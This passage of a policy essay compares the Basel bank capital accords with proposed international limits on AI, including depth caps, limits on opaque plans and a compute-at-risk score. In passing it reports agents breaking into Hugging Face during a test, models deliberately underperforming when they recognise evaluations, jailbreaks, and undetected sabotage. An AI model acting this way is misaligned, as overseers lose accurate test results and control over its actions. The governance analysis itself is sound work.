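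A penalty of 18 with certain detection would make B prefer joining, but A would still end up with −17 if B broke the limit anyway. Each state would therefore accept the limit only if it was confident that the other would too. For A to be safe accepting the limit first, denying access to B would have to reduce what B can take from A by more than 85%, from 20 to less than 3. In the banking example, a cut of more than 40% was enough.

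The figure of 20 is invented. If understandable plans are nearly as good as opaque ones, the gain might be 4, and a penalty of just over 1 would be enough. A developer might also gain little from a plan it cannot understand, since the plan could harm the developer as easily as its rivals. The example still shows why access to markets could settle the banking dispute but be far too weak for AI.

### Failures that created political demand

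Herstatt's collapse led to the Basel Committee, and the debt crisis of 1982 led to the American law behind the accord. AI had its own failure in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball traces the latest safety push to this break-in, and says The New York Times found that OpenAI had ignored security concerns its staff raised months earlier. Hiscott and Hendrycks also describe Team Human, a new public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

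The Accord came within three months of the break-in, whereas Congress took more than a year after the debt crisis began to pass the 1983 Act. But the Act was a law that banks had to obey. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" an earlier congressional report on AI, and said consensus was elusive.

In 1983 Congress got stricter bank regulation in exchange for funding the IMF. It could make a similar deal with AI companies, which want antitrust protection, by granting a waiver only to developers that accept a common limit.

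Failures also shape the rules that follow them. The Accord's controls address models breaking into computer systems, as happened at Hugging Face. No equally prominent public failure has resulted from an opaque plan, so politicians have less reason to demand limits on opaque plans. The Hugging Face break-in might still help bring about such limits if it persuades governments that they need to know what AI agents are planning.

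### Harm that crosses borders

A bank failure in one country can cause losses in another, and AI failures may spread more easily. Mehta gives the example of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. A jailbreak that works on one company's agents may also work on similar agents elsewhere before any company has finished its own review. States therefore have good reason to care how foreign developers behave.

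When harm is shared, each state is also more tempted to leave restraint to the other. Suppose a full limit adopted by both states is worth 25 to each, but half of that benefit comes from the other state's restraint. A state that acts alone gains 12.5 in safety and loses 20 to its rival, so even a government that values safety highly will not go first. Bank regulators had less of this problem because most of the benefit of safer banks stayed in their own countries.

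Governments must also agree on which harm they fear. After the Accord, Amodei said developers should work together to "win safely", meaning to win the AI race. If the United States and China each fear the other's victory most, AI's effect on everyone becomes a reason to go faster.

### A cost that nobody has measured

A higher capital requirement costs banks a few hundredths of a percentage point on their loans, or somewhat over a tenth by the highest official estimate. The only figures for AI are guesses about reasoning in numbers instead of words, which vary enormously, and there are no estimates for opaque plans.

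How much a limit burdens rivals also depends on when they adopt it. Most banks had to change little to meet the 8% minimum at first, because their ratios were already close to it. A cap on opaque serial depth, set a little above that of current designs, would likewise require little change from AI developers. They would give up designs they might have built later, not products that already earn them money. Each year they wait, more of them may invest in designs that a cap would exclude, and OpenAI has already used a limited form of hidden reasoning in Astra.

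Safety rules might reduce an AI developer's performance more over time, whereas an extra percentage point of capital costs a bank about the same each year. If hidden reasoning kept improving, a developer that gave it up would lose more performance every year and would be more tempted to break the agreement. A rule limiting AI systems to plans that people understand could have the same effect. A human team might understand nine in ten of the useful plans a system proposes today, but far fewer once the system can manage a whole company.

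### Measuring and inspecting

The Basel Committee needed more than a decade to settle on the 1988 ratio. The ratio was crude, and the countries disagreed about what counted as capital, but they could base it on accounts that banks already kept. Opaque serial depth is about as simple, and outsiders who know a model's design can calculate an upper limit on it.

According to Mehta, the main weakness of any such measure for AI is that "there is no accounting identity to audit". A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, so a bank that hides a debt must falsify something else to make its books balance, and the lender still has its own record of the debt. A developer can understate the depth of a secret prototype without falsifying anything else, and no other company has a record that would contradict it.

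For plans, the problem comes earlier, because there is no unit to count. Reviewers could report what share of an important plan's steps they can explain, but people can explain each step and still not understand the whole, as with the hospital plan and its car park.

Supervisors can inspect AI developers to some extent. Britain's AI Security Institute, the American government's AI testing centre (CAISI) and the EU's AI Office all employ people who understand machine learning. In August 2026 the leading American developers accepted a voluntary framework that lets the government review their most advanced models, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Bank supervision was also imperfect. In the 1990s foreign regulators could see Japanese banks' capital ratios but had to trust Japanese regulators to check the loans.

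Bank supervisors had the legal power to demand banks' records, and American supervisors could legally order a bank to raise its capital. Mehta points out that neither CAISI nor the Bureau of Industry and Security, the federal export-control agency that would collect reports under his proposal, can currently require developers to report AI incidents or punish them if they don't. The government does not plan to publish its August framework, so a foreign rival cannot tell which models officials review or what would count as failing. Trump doubted that outsiders could examine the models, telling reporters it was "very hard" to have someone "get into these models".

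Testing AI models is also difficult because some can recognise a test and deliberately do worse on it, as experiments that Mehta cites have found. The risk of a loan, by contrast, doesn't change when an examiner looks at it. The problem affects inspections of a model's behaviour but not of its design, since features such as the number of layers stay the same during an inspection.

China and the United States would find all of this harder because each would need evidence about models that the other regards as military secrets. Redwood Research's suggestion that evaluators interview employees could work among American companies, but a Chinese engineer would take a serious risk by telling an American inspector that a statement was false.

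### Time to correct mistakes

Regulators can act quickly when they want to. Britain and the United States agreed after three months of talks, and twelve countries had an accord eighteen months later. The Accord's deadlines for auditors and standards also fell within about four months of its signing.

Regulators take years to repair a rule. The Basel Committee spent five years replacing the 1988 accord, and several large members have still not applied all of its 2017 package. Mehta estimates that AI capabilities change over weeks to quarters, while the credit cycle lasts years.

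If the length of task that a model can do without writing down its reasoning tripled every year, it would grow about fivefold in those eighteen months and 243-fold in those five years. A depth limit might be less affected by this growth, because the standard design can get much larger without becoming much deeper. A list of forbidden techniques would go out of date quickly.

Mistakes in bank rules were also tolerable for a while. When guarantees on commercial paper went bad in 2007, governments rescued some banks and central banks lent to others. Mehta notes that AI has no equivalent of a central bank that can step in after the rules fail. Most AI failures will presumably be small, like most bank failures, and developers will be able to fix them. But improving the rules after each crisis would not help with the rare failure that nobody can reverse.

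### Internal models and the leverage ratio as a guide to AI rules

Hubinger's outcome test, which would hold back any AI model that can carry out sabotage unnoticed, resembles a bank's internal risk model. It is meant to measure the danger itself, so a developer with better monitoring can use a more capable design. But it also depends heavily on the developer's own choices, and a developer that has already paid for a model has a reason to make them in its own favour, much as German banks had a reason to underestimate defaults.

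A cap on opaque serial depth is more like the leverage ratio. It applies regardless of how dangerous a particular model is, which is crude but leaves less to argue about. A leverage ratio gives banks some reason to buy riskier assets, and a depth cap would similarly give developers a reason to fit as much hidden reasoning as possible into the depth allowed. How well either measure works also depends on when and where regulators check. Banks cut their repo lending for the last day of the quarter, and a developer could keep a deep model in its research department while reporting only the ones it sells. Redwood Research's request for figures on internal prototypes addresses this problem, much as reporting daily averages does for banks.

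Basel III uses both kinds of rule, and the banking record supports trying both for AI. But the comparison fails in at least three ways.

The most important difference between bank capital and a cap on a model's depth is that capital absorbs losses whatever causes them. A bank with capital of 10 survives a loss of 6 from bad mortgages, a rogue trader or something nobody thought of. A cap on depth makes one kind of misconduct easier to notice, but it doesn't reduce the damage if the monitors miss it. The closest equivalent of capital in AI would be a limit on what a system can do before someone stops it, such as how much money it can spend or which networks it can reach.

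The banking rules also share a unit, risk-weighted assets, so regulators can require the figure from a bank's internal models to be at least 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. A depth of 20,000 steps and a monitor's record of catching 194 of 200 sabotage attempts have no common unit, so regulators would have to apply the two AI rules separately.

Finally, a bank that breaches the rule with a capital ratio of 7.5% can recover gradually by selling some loans or raising a little capital. A developer whose model exceeds a cap on depth may have to discard the design and train another. The developer would therefore fight much harder over a small breach, and a regulator would be more reluctant to enforce the cap.

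### Two comparisons that others have drawn

One researcher spent about six weeks on a case study of the accords, including interviews, to inform standards for AI and biosecurity. The researcher argued that the Basel Committee succeeded by building consensus through constant consultation and personal relationships. This took many years, so the researcher argued that nobody should count on standards to delay advanced AI. The researcher was not enthusiastic about attempting Basel-like AI standards soon without much more work on building agreement first, and expected such an attempt to do worse unless there were numerous early warnings short of catastrophe.

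The warning about time is sound for a detailed international standard, and the long delays to Basel III support it, but it may be too pessimistic about a simple first limit. The Committee consulted for twelve years without producing a minimum capital requirement, then produced one within eighteen months of the Anglo-American agreement. The case study lists American power among the reasons for success, but the history suggests that power mattered at least as much as consensus. This is discouraging for AI for a different reason, since in 2026 the most powerful state is not pushing for a limit.

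The study also suggests that voluntary AI standards could be useful now, mainly because they would create the staff, agenda and institutions for later standards. The White House Accord fits that description fairly well. The study's advice on incentives is harder to apply. The researcher thought standards should match commercial incentives, or that their supporters should find ways to change those incentives, as supporters of the bank standards did. A limit on opaque plans is valuable precisely when an opaque plan would make more money, so it would need outside pressure from the start.

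Mehta's proposal is much more specific and covers the AI systems that developers use internally. Developers and outside researchers would report dangerous findings to a government clearing house, which would pass them to expert groups with plans ready. Developers would also have to meet "safety buffers", such as more testing, independent audits, slower deployment or tighter network isolation, and these would grow with the risk of each system.

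The main measure of risk would be:

effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and the most widely connected systems in the industry. A system with compute of 100, autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5 scores 40 (100 × 0.8 × 0.5). Two other measures adjust the buffers. The first is hours of adversarial testing, with less weight given to testers who are not independent or who have little access. For example, 1,000 hours by independent testers who can only send the model prompts might count as 200. The second is how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure.

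These three measures together stand in for Basel's risk-weighted capital requirement. Mehta matches five more banking mechanisms with AI versions:

| In banking | Mehta's version for AI |
|---|---|
| Surcharge on the largest banks | Stricter rules for the most important developers |
| Buffer that rises in a credit boom | Requirements that tighten when capabilities surge |
| Public disclosure of risks | Public reports on computing power, safety tests and incidents |
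| Plans for winding up a failed bank | Plans for shutting down a dangerous model |
| Expert staff at central banks | Government staff who can check developers' claims |

A developer could game the score by underrating its own system. If the developer in the example rated its system's autonomy at 0.6 and its reach at 0.4, the score would drop from 40 to 24 with no change in the system. Mehta therefore proposes that trained evaluators assign the factors from standard tables, which would act as a floor, and publish the developer's own figure beside the standard one. Auditors could check the ratings, and developers would face penalties for serious misreporting.

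Because the formula measures autonomy relative to the industry's most autonomous system, every developer could double its systems' autonomy and all their ratings would stay the same. Mehta considers it an advantage that the scale moves with the industry, and a separate index of capability surges might catch some of the change. But much of what a common limit has to prevent is rivals relaxing their standards together. The leverage ratio would be a natural remedy because it doesn't move with banks' estimates or with the industry, but Mehta doesn't include it in the list of mechanisms.

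The buffers also wouldn't prohibit opaque plans. A developer could run a system that makes such plans as long as the developer paid for enough testing and accepted the controls. This makes the proposal easier for rivals to accept, but testing can't replace understanding if a plan's harmful effects come years later.

Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banks fails in places. Besides the missing accounting identity and the lack of a rescuer, he notes that no market constantly reprices a developer's risk as lenders can reprice a bank's. He also raises the objection that his ratios and tiers could give false assurance, by looking rigorous without the conditions that make such tools work in banking. He therefore proposes testing the measures in a pilot before anyone relies on them. Testing first is right, but governments may not do so. Within a few years of 1988, supervisors, banks and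 investors were treating the 8% minimum, itself a compromise, as the mark of a sound bank.
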